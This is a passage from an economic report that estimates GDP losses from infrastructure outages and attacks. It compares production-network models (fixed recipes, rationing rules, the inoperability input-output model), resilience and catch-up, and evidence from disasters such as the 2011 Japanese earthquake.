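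Limits on credit cause a related problem. A firm that cannot borrow to pay suppliers before its own customers pay buys too few inputs, just as if the inputs were taxed. In *Distortions in Production Networks*, Bigio and La'O (2020) show that introducing a small distortion into an efficient economy leaves productivity almost unchanged but still lowers output. It widens the labor wedge, the gap between what an extra hour of work produces and the value the worker places on that hour of free time, so people work less. The size of this effect again depends on the sector's sales share. Applying their model to the financial crisis of 2008–2009, Bigio and La'O find that links between industries double the damage from tighter credit. An attack that interrupted lending or payments between firms could reduce output in this way even if every factory remained intact.

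A chain of bankruptcies could add to the loss. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) models firms that cannot adjust their plans after a shock and may be unable to pay one another. It finds that one sector's failure to produce can then cause a larger economic loss than Hulten's theorem predicts, because the lost production sets off defaults that spread to other producers and the financial system.

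## Shortages before anyone can adjust

On the first day of an outage, firms have the same suppliers, contracts and machines as the day before, and prices have not moved. The worked example with electricity at 4% of GDP showed how much the estimated loss depends on the elasticity of substitution an analyst chooses. Analysts can instead assume that firms cannot replace missing inputs at first, and then follow the shortage from each supplier to its customers.

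### Fixed recipes and equal cuts

In Elliott and Jackson's model, every producer has a recipe that fixes the amount of labor and of each input needed per unit of output. A carmaker without steering wheels cannot compensate by hiring more workers. It could change its recipe or find another supplier in the long run, but not in the short run.

Two rules determine how a shortage spreads. The first is proportional rationing, in which a supplier that can deliver only 90% of its usual output sends every customer 90% of its usual order. The second is that each customer produces only as much as its scarcest input allows. A factory that has 90% of its usual electricity, 95% of its usual steel and all of its workers makes 90% of its usual output, leaving some of the steel and labor unused.

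Having several suppliers of the same input reduces the shortage when one of them is damaged. If a factory buys half its steel from a mill that has lost 10% of its output and half from an undamaged mill, it is short of only 5% of its steel.

### The most that a shortage can cost

Elliott and Jackson prove that, under these rules, the loss cannot exceed

(fraction of supply lost) × (value of all final goods that use the input, directly or indirectly)

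When a missing input stops production of a final good, the loss includes the good's full value, even if the input is a tiny part of its cost. An estimate based on Hulten's theorem would include only the input's own sales.

The long-run estimate for a 5% loss in the $500 billion market for integrated circuits was about $25 billion. If nobody can adjust, losing 5% of the circuits also means losing 5% of the final goods that contain them. Those goods are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is $250 billion. The short-run loss is ten times the long-run loss because the final goods are worth ten times as much as the circuits. For basic chips that sell for a few cents each, the ratio would be far larger. These market values are annual, and buyers would start adjusting within a year, so the $250 billion is better understood as a loss of about $0.7 billion a day for as long as nobody adjusts.

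Almost every final good uses electricity, so the upper bound on the GDP loss from an electricity shortage is the fraction of supply lost times GDP. A 10% shortage could therefore reduce GDP by up to 10% while it lasts, compared with the 0.4% implied by electricity's sales share of 4%.

Elliott and Jackson show that the loss reaches the bound if every producer of the damaged input loses the same fraction of its output and all producers of any given good use the same kinds of inputs. Customers then can't switch to an undamaged supplier, and no competitor has a method that avoids the input, so a 10% shortage remains a 10% shortage at every step down the chain. The failure of a national grid roughly meets these conditions, unlike a failure at one of many power stations.

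In a network without loops, the loss also reaches the bound if every route from raw materials to the affected final goods runs through the damaged producers. This becomes more common when transport costs fall far enough that each good comes from the single cheapest producer, because damage to that producer then affects the entire industry. Breakdowns become rarer because fewer suppliers can fail, but each one does more harm.

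The short-run loss therefore depends on the shape of the network, which Hulten's theorem leaves out. In one of the paper's examples, a raw material has a sales share of 10%, and the economy makes two final goods of equal value. In the long run, a 10% loss of the material reduces GDP by about 1%, whichever goods use it. In the short run, it reduces GDP by 5% if one final good needs the material and by 10% if both do.

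### Following a shortage around a loop

Supply networks often contain loops. Power stations burn gas, for instance, and some pipelines use electric pumps to move it. Elliott and Jackson trace a shortage through any network, with or without loops, by repeating a short procedure:

1. Reduce the output of the damaged producers by the fraction lost, and cut their deliveries to every customer in proportion.
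2. For each customer, find the input that is now scarcest, and reduce the customer's output to match.
3. Cut that customer's own deliveries in proportion, and go back to step 2 until nothing changes.

Without loops, the procedure ends after a finite number of steps. With loops, it can continue forever in smaller and smaller steps, but it provably converges to the largest output the rules allow.

One of the paper's examples shows how much harm a loop can do. A supplier loses 10% of its output. Firm A gets a quarter of its material from this supplier and the rest from an undamaged one, so it loses 2.5% of its output. Firm B gets all of its material from the damaged supplier and loses 10%. Firm C buys 70% of an input from A and 30% from B, so it loses 0.7 × 2.5% + 0.3 × 10%, or 4.75%. At this point, the three final goods have lost between 2.5% and 4.75% of their output.

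But A also depends on C's product, through another firm. A receives 4.75% less of it and has to cut its output by 4.75%. That raises C's loss to 6.3%, which forces A to cut again, and in later rounds C's loss rises to 7.4%, 8.2% and eventually 10%. All three final goods end up 10% short, exactly the upper bound, although A still has an undamaged source for three quarters of its material. The procedure gives only the end point, not the number of days the rounds take, which depends on delivery times and the stocks each firm holds.

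### When scarce supply goes to its best use

When suppliers cut deliveries to all customers equally, some of the remaining supply is wasted. Elliott and Jackson define a medium run in which producers still cannot change their production recipes or exceed their earlier output, but prices have adjusted and suppliers sell to whoever values the input most.

Suppose an economy makes two final goods, one with sales of $9 and the other with sales of $1, and each uses half the supply of a raw material. If that supply falls by 10% and both goods bear the shortage equally, GDP falls by 10%. If the $1 good bears the whole shortage, its output falls by 20% and GDP falls by only 2%.

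In this example, the material sells for $2 in total, a sales share of 20%, so Hulten's theorem also predicts a 2% loss. The two answers agree because the shortage affects only the $1 good, where a unit of material is worth no more than its price. This holds until the shortage reaches 50%, when no material is left for the $1 good. Any further shortage cuts production of the $9 good, where each unit of material supports nine times as much output.

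Better rationing can also keep inputs from going unused. In another example, a final good needs a material both directly and inside a component, and one of the material's two suppliers loses half its output. If that supplier halves its deliveries to every customer, output of the final good falls by 37.5%, because the component becomes scarcer than the material and some of the material sits unused. If it sends everything it has left to the component maker, the loss is 25%.

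Elliott and Jackson prove that there is no limit to how much larger the short-run loss can be than the medium-run loss. They cite California's rolling blackouts in the summer of 2020 as an example of proportional rationing, because the cuts spared some emergency services but otherwise ignored how valuable each use was. More recent contracts in California give some customers priority in exchange for different prices. Elliott and Jackson leave it to empirical work to measure how quickly scarce supplies reach their best uses.

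### The inoperability input-output model

Engineers have used another method for this problem since 2001, when the systems engineer Yacov Haimes and a colleague proposed the inoperability input-output model. Santos and Haimes (2004), in *Modeling the Demand Reduction Input‐Output (I‐O) Inoperability Due to Terrorism*, adapted it to terrorist attacks. A sector's inoperability is the fraction of its planned output that it fails to produce. Barker and Santos, in *Measuring the Efficacy of Inventory with a Dynamic Input-Output Model*, give the equation as

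q = A\*q + c\*

where q is the list of the sectors' inoperabilities and c\* is the lost demand from final buyers, as a fraction of each sector's planned output. The matrix A\* holds the links between sectors. Its entry in row i and column j is the fraction of sector i's output that sector j normally buys.

In their two-sector example, sector 1 produces $1 million a day, of which it uses 15% itself and sells 50% to sector 2. Sector 2 produces $2 million a day, sells 10% to sector 1 and uses 5% itself. The equations are

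q₁ = 0.15q₁ + 0.50q₂ + c₁

q₂ = 0.10q₁ + 0.05q₂ + c₂

Suppose final buyers cut their purchases from sector 2 by $200,000 a day, which is 10% of its output, so c₂ = 0.10 and c₁ = 0. Solving the equations gives output losses of q₂ = 11.2% in sector 2 and q₁ = 6.6% in sector 1, which total about $290,000 a day.

The method is popular partly because it needs only a published input-output table and no elasticities. The applications that Barker and Santos list include studies of cyberattacks and of the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States.

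The model passes losses from buyers to their suppliers, though, which is the wrong direction for an attack on infrastructure. In the example, sector 1 loses output because it sells half of its product to sector 2, and its equation doesn't depend on whether it buys anything from sector 2. In the three-sector economy from the start of this report, the power company buys nothing from the factories, so the model would predict full factory output during a complete blackout.

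The method's developers recognized the limitation in *Supply- and Output-Side Extensions to the Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructures* (2007), which describes the original model as demand-driven and adds two other versions. In *Reflections on the Inoperability Input–Output Model*, Dietzenbacher and Miller (2015) argue that the original is a straightforward application of the standard input-output model, in which production follows demand. They suggest two less standard input-output methods for studying disasters.

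An analyst can try to get around the problem by entering the damage to supply as a fall in demand, but this counts part of the damage twice. In the example, entering a 20% loss for both sectors gives inoperabilities of 38% and 25%. Entering a 100% loss gives 191% for sector 1, which is impossible. That entry is also invalid, since c₁ cannot exceed 0.35 when final buyers take only 35% of sector 1's output.

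Real shocks often limit supply and demand at the same time. *Simultaneous supply and demand constraints in input-output networks* (2021) found that existing input-output techniques gave infeasible results for the pandemic lockdowns in Germany, Italy and Spain.

### Which inputs are critical

Elliott and Jackson's short-run analysis has the opposite weakness, because it treats every input in a recipe as indispensable. Steelmakers buy from restaurants, presumably for canteens and client dinners, so if the recipe is fixed, closing restaurants would stop steel production. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to argue for a recipe that fixes only the inputs an industry cannot do without.

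To identify those inputs, they commissioned a survey of analysts at the data firm IHS Markit. For each of 55 industries, the analysts judged whether production could continue for two months without each of its inputs. An input scored 1 if critical, 0 if not, and 0.5 if in between. Steelmaking cannot continue without iron and energy, but it can continue for a considerable time without restaurants or management consultants.

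The model then runs day by day, with no role for prices. Each industry produces the smallest of three amounts: what its available workers can make, what its stocks of critical inputs allow, and what its customers have ordered. If it cannot fill all its orders, it cuts deliveries to all customers by the same proportion. In the version that performed best, losing half of an input that falls between critical and non-critical reduces output by a quarter, and losing all of it reduces output by half.

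The first version, *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2020), came out on May 21, 2020, as the United Kingdom was easing its first lockdown. It forecast that British GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019. The fall was later officially estimated at 22.1%. The median forecast from other institutions and financial firms was 16.6%, and the Bank of England's was 30%.

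One accurate forecast of one recession is weak evidence for a particular recipe. The 2021 paper reports results for six versions of the lockdown and five kinds of recipe, from one in which every input is indispensable to one in which firms can replace any input with any other. When every input was indispensable, modelled output fell by about 50% under a severe lockdown, but the model's error was only 4 to 6 percentage points under a mild one. A severe lockdown with flexible recipes can produce much the same recession as a mild one with rigid recipes, so total GDP is not enough to tell which combination is right. The lockdown that fitted best was also based on the Italian government's list of essential industries, and the paper suggests that it fitted because many British firms closed without being ordered to.

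Forecasts for individual industries were less accurate, with an average error of 12 to 14 percentage points. The model predicted that car production would fall to about 63% of its normal level, but it fell to just over 20%. For air transport, the model predicted about 50%, and the actual figure was 3%. The model leaves out shortages of imported parts, which may partly explain the error for cars.

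Pichler and colleagues also used the model to simulate damage to one industry at a time, which more closely resembles an attack. Cutting supply by 80% in the repair and installation of machinery, which makes up less than 0.5% of the economy, reduced total output by about half within a month. The same cut in "other services", an industry at least six times as large, reduced total output by 6%.

The result for repair is probably too extreme. The analysts rated inputs by whether an industry could last two months without them, but the model stops production as soon as stocks run out. A factory can often postpone maintenance for a few weeks, but not its use of electricity. If the analysts had been asked about two days instead, their list of critical industries would be shorter but would surely still include power.

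No simple statistic predicted which industries were dangerous. When every input was indispensable, the damage depended mainly on an industry's upstreamness, the average number of production steps between it and the final consumer. When firms could replace any input, the industry's size mattered instead. With the critical-input recipe, both mattered, but together they explained much less of the variation in damage.

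In the 2020 version, reopening only a few industries could lower total output. This is probably because the reopened industries order scarce inputs, and suppliers that ration by cutting all orders in the same proportion then send less to industries that were already running.

### Orders fixed before the shock

Even when inputs can partly replace one another, firms may have committed to orders, hiring and prices before an outage begins. *Rigidity and default in production networks* models this with Cobb–Douglas production, which allows such substitution. Firms in the model know the probabilities of various shocks but must make these commitments before they learn which one will occur. Suppliers that fall short then ration their output in proportion to customers' orders.

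Because prices are already set, a power company that delivers 20% of its normal supply earns 20% of its normal revenue. In the three-sector economy, its sales share falls from 4% to about 0.85%, even though electricity is scarce. Its importance to other producers has not changed, so a further 1% loss of productivity still lowers GDP by about 0.04%, nearly five times what the current sales share implies. The paper proves that, outside a special case, some sector's effect on GDP will sometimes exceed its sales share, and that this can happen even if no firm has debt.

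The 80% outage still reduces GDP by 6.2%, the same as in the ordinary Cobb–Douglas calculation with the original 4% share. This route therefore makes sales figures recorded during a disruption misleading, but it does not by itself turn a small outage into a large one.

Debt matters because firms still have to pay their workers during an outage. With 80% of the electricity gone, the factories' output and revenue fall by 4.8%, but their costs fall by only 2.4% because wages are $95 of their usual $98 in costs. Factories that thought an outage too unlikely to allow for in their prices lose about 2.4% of normal sales, and those that also borrowed heavily cannot repay their banks in full. With fixed recipes, revenue would fall by 80% and costs by the same 2.4%.

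Banks anticipate some defaults and charge higher interest, which raises prices and reduces planned output before any shock. In the model, defaults after a shock determine who bears the financial loss, but bankrupt firms do not shut down. Closures after a long outage would add to the damage.

### One outage in every model

The three-sector economy allows a direct comparison. Its power company sells $3 of electricity to factories and $1 to households, in an economy with a GDP of $100. The table gives the loss of GDP while a shortage lasts, with no stocks and no later fall in spending by people who have lost their wages:

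| Assumptions | 10% of electricity lost | 50% lost | 80% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas recipes, with or without orders fixed in advance | 0.4% | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Inoperability model | 0.4% | no solution | no solution |
| Factories can run without electricity | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Electricity is an in-between input for factories | 5% | 25% | 40% |
| Fixed recipes, scarce supply goes to its best use | 0.4% | 34% | 73% |
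| Fixed recipes, equal cuts for everyone | 10% | 50% | 80% |

Households buy only a quarter of the electricity, so a fall in their demand can reduce total use by at most a quarter. The inoperability model therefore has no solution for the larger outages.

For a 10% shortage, the rationing rule matters most. The last two rows have identical recipes, but the loss is 25 times as large when everyone takes the same cut. If suppliers can direct electricity to its best use, households give up some of theirs, and each dollar's worth of missing electricity costs the economy one dollar. Once the shortage passes 25%, households have none left to give up, and each further dollar's worth stops about $33 of factory production.

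Once the shortage reaches 80%, the rationing rule hardly matters, because even the best allocation leaves most factories without power. The remaining gap, between 6.2% and at least 73%, comes almost entirely from whether factories can replace electricity with labor.

Under fixed recipes with equal cuts, an 80% loss of output at the shop chain, which sells only to households, reduces GDP by 3.2%, while the same loss at the power company reduces it by 80%. The sales rule cannot show this difference between Walmart and electricity.

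Equal cuts are usually the more realistic rule for a sudden blackout, even when the shortage is small, because an operator that can disconnect only whole districts cannot redirect power from empty homes to a factory on the same line.

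## How long an outage lasts and what is recovered

The percentages in the last table apply to each day of a shortage, in an economy that holds no stocks. To turn one of them into a sum of money, an analyst also needs the length of the outage, the catch-up (lost output that firms make good afterwards) and any damage that continues once supply is back:

total loss = (output lost per day × days) − catch-up + later losses

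In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.2, an 80% loss of electricity lowers output by about 56%. Over three days, the economy loses 1.7 days of normal output, or 0.46% of a year's GDP. For an economy that produces $1 trillion a year, that is $4.6 billion. If firms later make up half of the lost output, the loss falls to 0.23% of GDP, or $2.3 billion.

Disaster agencies and insurers make the same calculation for single businesses. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Hazus Earthquake Model Technical Manual* (2024) multiplies a business's daily income by its expected days out of action, then subtracts the income the business can recover later. Insurers also deduct sales that a client makes up after the interruption.

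The length of an outage is often the hardest part of the loss to estimate. Rose and Huyck (2012), in *Improving Catastrophe Modeling for Business Interruption Insurance Needs*, modeled a severe hurricane hitting a food company whose warehouse had $250,000 a year of business interruption cover. They estimated a 72-day recovery and a $49,000 loss using general data for the area, but 216 days and $148,000 using correct details of the building, even though the expected physical damage fell from 12% to 9%.

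### Buffers and the loss per day

Buffers delay or reduce the loss. They include stocks of parts and fuel, backup generators, and purchases that customers are willing to put off. Suppose a factory holds two days of parts when its supplier closes for ten days. It loses no output for the first two days and all of it for the next five. On the eighth day it finds another supplier for half of its parts and runs at half output for the last three days. The total loss is 6.5 days of output. The loss per day rises when the stock runs out and falls when the firm adapts.

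A blackout can follow a different order, because most users have no stock of electricity. *Economic Resilience to Disasters* (Rose, 2009) describes a total power failure caused by the loss of a major transformer. Output drops at once, recovers a little as firms improvise, and then stays level for a while. Later it may fall again, increasing the daily loss, because stocks of other goods run out, customers leave and staff will no longer put up with emergency measures such as working without air conditioning. The main recovery begins only when the new transformer arrives.

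In a model of a hypothetical magnitude 7.0 earthquake near San Francisco, backup power at cell sites helps only briefly. *Economic Consequences of the HayWired Scenario* (Sue Wing, Wei and colleagues, 2021) assumes that half of all cell sites have batteries that drain on the first day and the other half have generators with three days of fuel. In Alameda County, this equipment raises the share of phone and data demand that networks can meet on day 1 from 8.5% to 16.5%. On day 3, the gain is only 0.4 percentage points. Portable generators and mobile cell sites take up to a week to arrive, but they avoid 41% of the GDP loss from the phone and data outage, compared with 15% for the fixed equipment.

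Generators also need fuel deliveries. In the same scenario, a plan to keep the water utilities' generators fueled cuts the GDP loss caused by water outages from $911 million to $508 million. An attack that stopped fuel deliveries as well as power would remove much of that benefit.

### Static and dynamic resilience

Adam Rose, an economist at the University of Southern California, separates two ways of limiting a loss. Static economic resilience is the ability to keep producing with whatever inputs remain. Dynamic economic resilience is the ability to speed up repair. He measures static resilience as the share of the largest plausible loss that an economy avoids:

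static resilience = (maximum loss − actual loss) / maximum loss

For ordinary disasters, Rose calculates the maximum loss by assuming that output falls in proportion to the missing input. For an input that every producer needs, this maximum equals Elliott and Jackson's upper bound on short-run losses.

The 1994 Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles cut off at most 8.3% of electricity service. A survey of more than 1,000 firms implied that the outage cost 1.9% of one day's output, which Rose converts into a resilience of 77%. That is probably too high because it uses the peak shortage, and nearly everyone had power again within 24 hours. If service returned at a steady pace, the average shortage over the day was about 4%, and resilience was about 54%. Even so, the loss was more than ten times what the sales rule gives for a 4% shortage.

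Rose's best-known figure is that firms in the World Trade Center area avoided 72% of the maximum potential loss from the attacks of September 11, 2001. Rose (2021) puts that maximum at $58.4 billion, the loss if every firm in the area had gone out of business. About 95% of them relocated instead, which took two to four months, and the actual loss was $16.1 billion. The 72% depends heavily on the $58.4 billion maximum, which assumes that nobody else would have taken over any of the failed firms' business.

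Sue Wing and colleagues estimate how much of the GDP loss each response avoids when a single service fails in their earthquake scenario:

| Response | Water | Power | Phone and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing work that does not need the service | 86% | 13% | 59% |
| Catching up afterwards | 34% | 40% | 41% |
| All responses together | 91% | 49% | 90% |

The percentages overlap, and the last row includes other measures, such as saving water and providing backup power for phone networks. Firms can work around a lack of water far more easily than a lack of power. The estimates rest on a 1991 study, which put the share of retail work that depends on water at 20% and on electricity at 90%. For computer and chip factories, the electricity share was 100%.

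These percentages are more useful than the scenario's dollar figures for power. The model treats the six months after the earthquake as one period, so it spreads a severe outage of a few days over half a year. Power cuts affect an average of 3.9% of customers in Alameda County over that period and lower the county's GDP by only 0.04%, less than even the sales rule would predict. Averaging the outage this way is the error described earlier, and it probably makes the estimated loss far too small.

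Dynamic resilience reduces losses by speeding up recovery. If repair crews end the three-day outage after two days, they prevent a third of the loss, before counting any production made up later. After large disasters, a shortage of money for rebuilding often slows recovery. Rose (2016), in *Measuring Economic Resilience to Disasters*, cites an estimate that more and earlier investment after China's 2008 Wenchuan earthquake could have cut business interruption losses by 30% and shortened the recovery by a year.

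### How much output firms make up later

Analysts usually estimate catch-up with a recapture factor, the share of lost output that a sector can produce later through overtime, extra shifts or weekend work. FEMA expects the factor to be high for durable goods, because a customer who cannot get a refrigerator this week will often buy it next month. It is low for perishable goods and for services used on the spot, such as hotel rooms and entertainment. Factories that already run three shifts a day have less room to catch up, though some can add weekend work.

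Published estimates vary widely. Rose reports that catch-up can recover from 30% to 99% of potential losses, depending on the sector. Sue Wing and colleagues halve FEMA's factors, because many firms lack spare capacity and some customers cancel their orders. They also reduce the factors as a disruption goes on, and set them to zero after a year:

| Sector | Output lost in days 1–90 | Days 91–180 | Days 181–270 | Days 271–360 |
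|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy and light industry | 49% | 37% | 25% | 12% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 44% | 33% | 22% | 11% |
| Government | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Schools, health care, hotels | 30% | 23% | 15% | 8% |
| Repair and personal services | 26% | 19% | 13% | 6% |

The three-day outage costs 0.23% of annual GDP with the highest factor in the table and 0.34% with the lowest. With FEMA's original factor for factories, about 98%, the loss almost disappears. The halving is a judgment, and surveys don't settle whether it is right. Rose suspects that they understate catch-up, because managers may not connect extra shifts months later with the outage that made them necessary. He also warns that most simulations measure what firms could recover, which is more than they do recover.

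Long outages leave more output unrecovered because the losses take longer to replace. The three-day outage destroys 1.7 days of output, which an economy that can run 5% above normal needs about 34 days to replace. If the same outage lasted 30 days, replacing everything would take about 11 months, and many customers would have given up by then. Idle capacity also matters. Markhvida and Baker (2023) cite research in which a recession dampens the indirect losses from a disaster, because unused workers and machines can make up lost production, while a boom amplifies them.

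Each firm's catch-up also depends on its suppliers and customers. A car plant cannot run a Saturday shift if the maker of its seats is still closed. Using a later model of the San Francisco earthquake, *The long shadow of a major disaster* (Sue Wing, Rose and colleagues, 2024) found that catch-up could offset a substantial part of the loss only if barriers among suppliers and customers came down quickly. Basic input-output models leave out catch-up. *A refined adaptive regional input-output model* (Issa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that such models tend to overstate disaster losses, and that newer versions let sectors produce more than usual during the recovery.

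### Losses that outlast the outage

Some losses continue after an outage ends. A firm that cannot cover its costs may close, and its staff and equipment may stand idle for months. Dona et al. (2019) describe downtime as a serious threat to the finances of small and medium-sized firms. Customers who find another supplier may also never return, which is why Rose's diagram of a power failure ends with output below its starting level. Part of that loss falls on the firm but not on the economy, because a rival gains the sales. The country loses if the new supplier is abroad or less efficient.

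An outage can also destroy goods and machines. Food spoils without refrigeration, and molten metal can harden inside a smelter that loses power. An attack that damages equipment can prolong the outage, since operators may restore software in days but wait months for a large transformer.

A small loss of capacity that persists after an outage can reduce GDP by more than the outage itself. If the three-day blackout puts 1% of the economy's capacity out of use, and firms replace it at a steady pace over the following year, the loss over that year averages 0.5% of GDP, compared with 0.46% during the blackout. An estimate made in the week after the attack would include very little of this later loss.

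Evidence on the size of lasting losses comes mostly from models of physical disasters. Sue Wing, Rose and Wein (2016), in *Economic consequence analysis of the Arkstorm scenario*, simulated a catastrophic storm in California. Five years later, flood damage to buildings accounted for most of the GDP loss, and the economy did not always return to its earlier path. Rebuilding promptly, partly with outside money, cut the impact by about half. A cyberattack that leaves buildings and machines intact should do less lasting harm, so the storm is a better guide to attacks that destroy equipment.

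### When spending falls in other sectors

A supply failure can also reduce demand at businesses that still have everything they need to operate. Employees of businesses affected by a power outage may earn less and therefore spend less, and the US National Academies count the sales that firms lose as a result among the outage's indirect costs.

Suppose an economy has two sectors, A and B, whose workers each earn $50 and divide their spending equally between the two. An attack closes A. Its workers have no savings, so they stop buying, and B loses $25 of sales. B's workers still earn $50 but can no longer buy from A. If they spend all their money on B's goods, B's sales recover to $50 and the economy loses only A's output. If they instead save the $25 they would have spent on A until it reopens, B sells only $25 of goods, and the total loss is $75 instead of $50. B's workers may then lose pay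 as well.

Guerrieri, Lorenzoni and colleagues (2022) show in *Macroeconomic Implications of COVID-19* that closing some sectors reduces demand in the open ones when people would rather postpone spending than switch to other goods. This happens more readily when workers who lose their pay cannot borrow. Losing goods that are hard to replace therefore does extra damage. In *Supply and Demand in Disaggregated Keynesian Economies*, Baqaee and Farhi (2022) find that complementary inputs in production strengthen the effect. They estimate that supply shocks and demand shocks each explain about half of the fall in US GDP between February and May 2020. This split does not measure the spillover from closed to open sectors, because the pandemic also changed what people wanted to buy.

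The effect is probably small in an outage of a few days, when most employees still receive their normal wages. It grows once employers start to withhold pay or dismiss staff. It also reduces how much lost production is made up later, because a factory gains nothing from extra shifts if its customers can no longer afford the goods.

Measured indirect losses from earthquakes are moderate. Markhvida and Baker report that total losses in five large earthquakes were 1.08 to 1.37 times the direct losses. These ratios don't apply to cyberattacks, because direct earthquake losses include a great deal of property damage. If an attack damages no property, business interruption can account for nearly all of the loss.

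### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts what people buy and sell, so it leaves out most of the harm an outage does to households. A death reduces GDP only through the loss of the person's work, so the death of a retired patient on a home ventilator would not reduce it. US agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they assess regulations. At that value, 100 deaths would add more than $1 billion to the cost of a blackout.

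GDP also leaves out fear and unpaid time, such as hours spent fetching water or caring for children whose school has closed. It omits the evenings and weekends that workers give up to bring output back to normal over the year. Some of the harm raises GDP, because GDP counts the groceries that replace spoiled food and the generators that people buy after a frightening blackout.

In the San Francisco earthquake scenario, households lose a total of 57 million days of water service. Sue Wing and colleagues estimate that bottled water, portable toilets and trips to take a shower cost each household $90 per day, or $5.2 billion in total, compared with a GDP loss of $0.9 billion from the water outage. Other published values for a day without water raise the household cost to as much as $33 billion. For electricity, they count only $450 million of spoiled food, but FEMA's standard value for a day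 without power gives $3.9 billion.

Leaving out household costs can change which attack looks worst. If an analyst compared only GDP, an attack that cost carmakers $2 billion of output would look more than twice as serious as the water outage. With household costs included, the water outage would be about three times as costly as the attack on the carmakers.

A national total also does not show where the harm falls. *The long shadow of a major disaster* puts the loss of welfare at 0.4% across California, but it can be ten times as large in the hardest-hit areas. *Economic Resilience* (2014) argues that the effect on people's welfare depends on both the initial damage and how far their consumption falls during the recovery.

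## What past disruptions show about substitution

In the worked examples, the GDP loss from an 80% cut in electricity ranged from about 6% to 80%, mostly because of different assumptions about how easily producers can replace what they lose. To measure how easily they can, economists look for events that took an input away from firms for reasons unrelated to the firms. If a carmaker buys less steel in a month when its output falls, a steel shortage may have reduced the output, or weak demand for cars may have reduced both. A flood at a distant steel mill has little effect on demand for cars, so any fall in the carmaker's output probably comes from the missing steel.

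Storms, an earthquake and the end of Russian gas deliveries to Germany all provide evidence about substitution. None of them removed a whole infrastructure sector from a national economy, so applying the results to an attack takes some judgment.

### Storms that hit a supplier but not its customer

Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, compared the sales growth of companies whose supplier had suffered a disaster with that of companies whose suppliers had not. They used 41 US disasters between 1978 and 2013, from the eruption of Mount St. Helens to Hurricane Sandy, each of which lasted less than 30 days and did at least $1 billion of damage. Listed US companies must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, which let the researchers match suppliers in the disaster counties with customers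 elsewhere. They dropped pairs with headquarters less than 300 miles apart, because the same disaster could have hit both.

Sales growth at the suppliers fell by 3 to 5 percentage points for three quarters. At their customers it fell by 2 to 3 points, although a typical supplier accounted for only about 2.5% of its customer's costs. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, a 4% loss of output at such a supplier would reduce the customer's output by about 0.1% (4% × 2.5%). With a fixed recipe and no other source, it would reduce the customer's output by the full 4%. The measured loss is much closer to the loss expected with a fixed recipe.

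A disaster in a supplier's county affected a firm's sales only while the two firms were trading. Disasters in the counties of former or future suppliers made no difference, so a general slump in those regions cannot explain the result.

Barrot and Sauvagnat also sorted suppliers by three signs that their products are hard to replace. The table gives the fall in the customer's sales growth, in percentage points:

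| Sign that the product is hard to replace | Supplier with this sign hit | Supplier without it hit |
|---|---|---|
| Industry sells differentiated goods | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| High research spending | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Many patents | 3.9 | 2.0 |

These measures show whether a customer can switch suppliers. They would count electricity as easy to replace because kilowatt-hours are interchangeable and traded on exchanges, but switching suppliers does not help a factory when the whole grid is down. The median disaster affected only 8% of sales in the supplier's industry, so the study provides little evidence about an outage that stops every supplier at once.

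The results also suggest that customers lost the sales for good, contrary to the high recapture factors (the share of lost output that firms make up later) in some disaster models. Customers' losses peaked about a year after the disaster, later than their suppliers' losses, and their sales growth did not rebound above normal afterwards. Their share prices also fell by about 1%. But the data are quarterly, so a factory that made up a three-day outage with overtime in the same quarter would show no loss.

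For every $1 of sales that suppliers lost, customers lost $2.40. That ratio is not a GDP multiplier, because sales count the same inputs more than once and competitors may have picked up some of the business. The sample covers only listed companies, and each supplier's recorded location is its headquarters, where the average firm has 60% of its staff. Some suppliers counted as hit therefore had undamaged factories, so the measured effect is probably too small.

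### One earthquake, two very different estimates

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off northeast Japan caused a tsunami and the failure of the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant. Japanese manufacturing output fell by about 15 percentage points within a month and did not return to trend until July. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2015) attributes much of the decline to months of power outages. Eastern Japan's grid runs at 50 hertz and western Japan's at 60, so the west could not easily make up the east's shortage.

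Boehm and colleagues studied what happened to Japanese-owned factories in the United States. Parts and materials from Japan made up nearly 22% of these factories' costs, compared with 1% at other firms. The researchers used confidential US census and customs records to track monthly imports, and compared the Japanese-owned firms with other multinationals of similar size and industry. They had no monthly output figures, so they used each firm's exports to Canada and Mexico as a stand-in.

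Output fell as soon as imports did, and by about the same percentage. Two months after the earthquake, exports to Canada and Mexico, the stand-in for output, were 53% below trend. If the elasticity of substitution had been 1, halving the supply of Japanese parts would have cut output by only about 14%. The car industry publishes monthly production, which provides a check on the export figure. Production at Japanese carmakers' North American plants was 59% below trend in the same month.

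Boehm and colleagues estimated each firm's normal mix of inputs from the six months before the earthquake. They then found the elasticity that best explained how output responded to the abnormal mix in the six months after it. For Japanese-owned firms, the elasticity was 0.2 between Japanese materials and other materials, and 0.03 between all materials and the firm's own labor and capital. Other US firms that imported from Japan had elasticities among materials of 0.42 to 0.62.

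Import prices showed little systematic change. Instead, some deliveries failed to arrive, as in the short run of Elliott and Jackson's model, where suppliers ration goods before prices can adjust.

The Japanese-owned plants in these estimates bought most of their imported parts from within their own corporate group, and such parts are often made for a single product. A plant that needs a specific transmission from its parent company has fewer options than one that needs sheet steel. The other importers could substitute more easily, but their elasticity was still far below 1. The 550 firms in the sample accounted for more than 80% of US imports of Japanese materials, so the result is unlikely to reflect only a few carmakers. The 0.03 figure is much less certain, because its confidence interval (the range of values consistent with the data) reaches 0.67 in the published version.

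Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) followed the same earthquake through supply chains inside Japan. A credit-reporting agency supplied records on about half of all Japanese firms, including the names of their suppliers and customers. The researchers compared firms close to the disaster area in the supply network with firms further removed from it. In the following year, sales growth was lower by:

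- 3.8 percentage points at firms with a supplier in the disaster area
- 3.1 points at firms with a customer there
- 2.8 points at customers of those customers
- 2.1 points at suppliers of those suppliers

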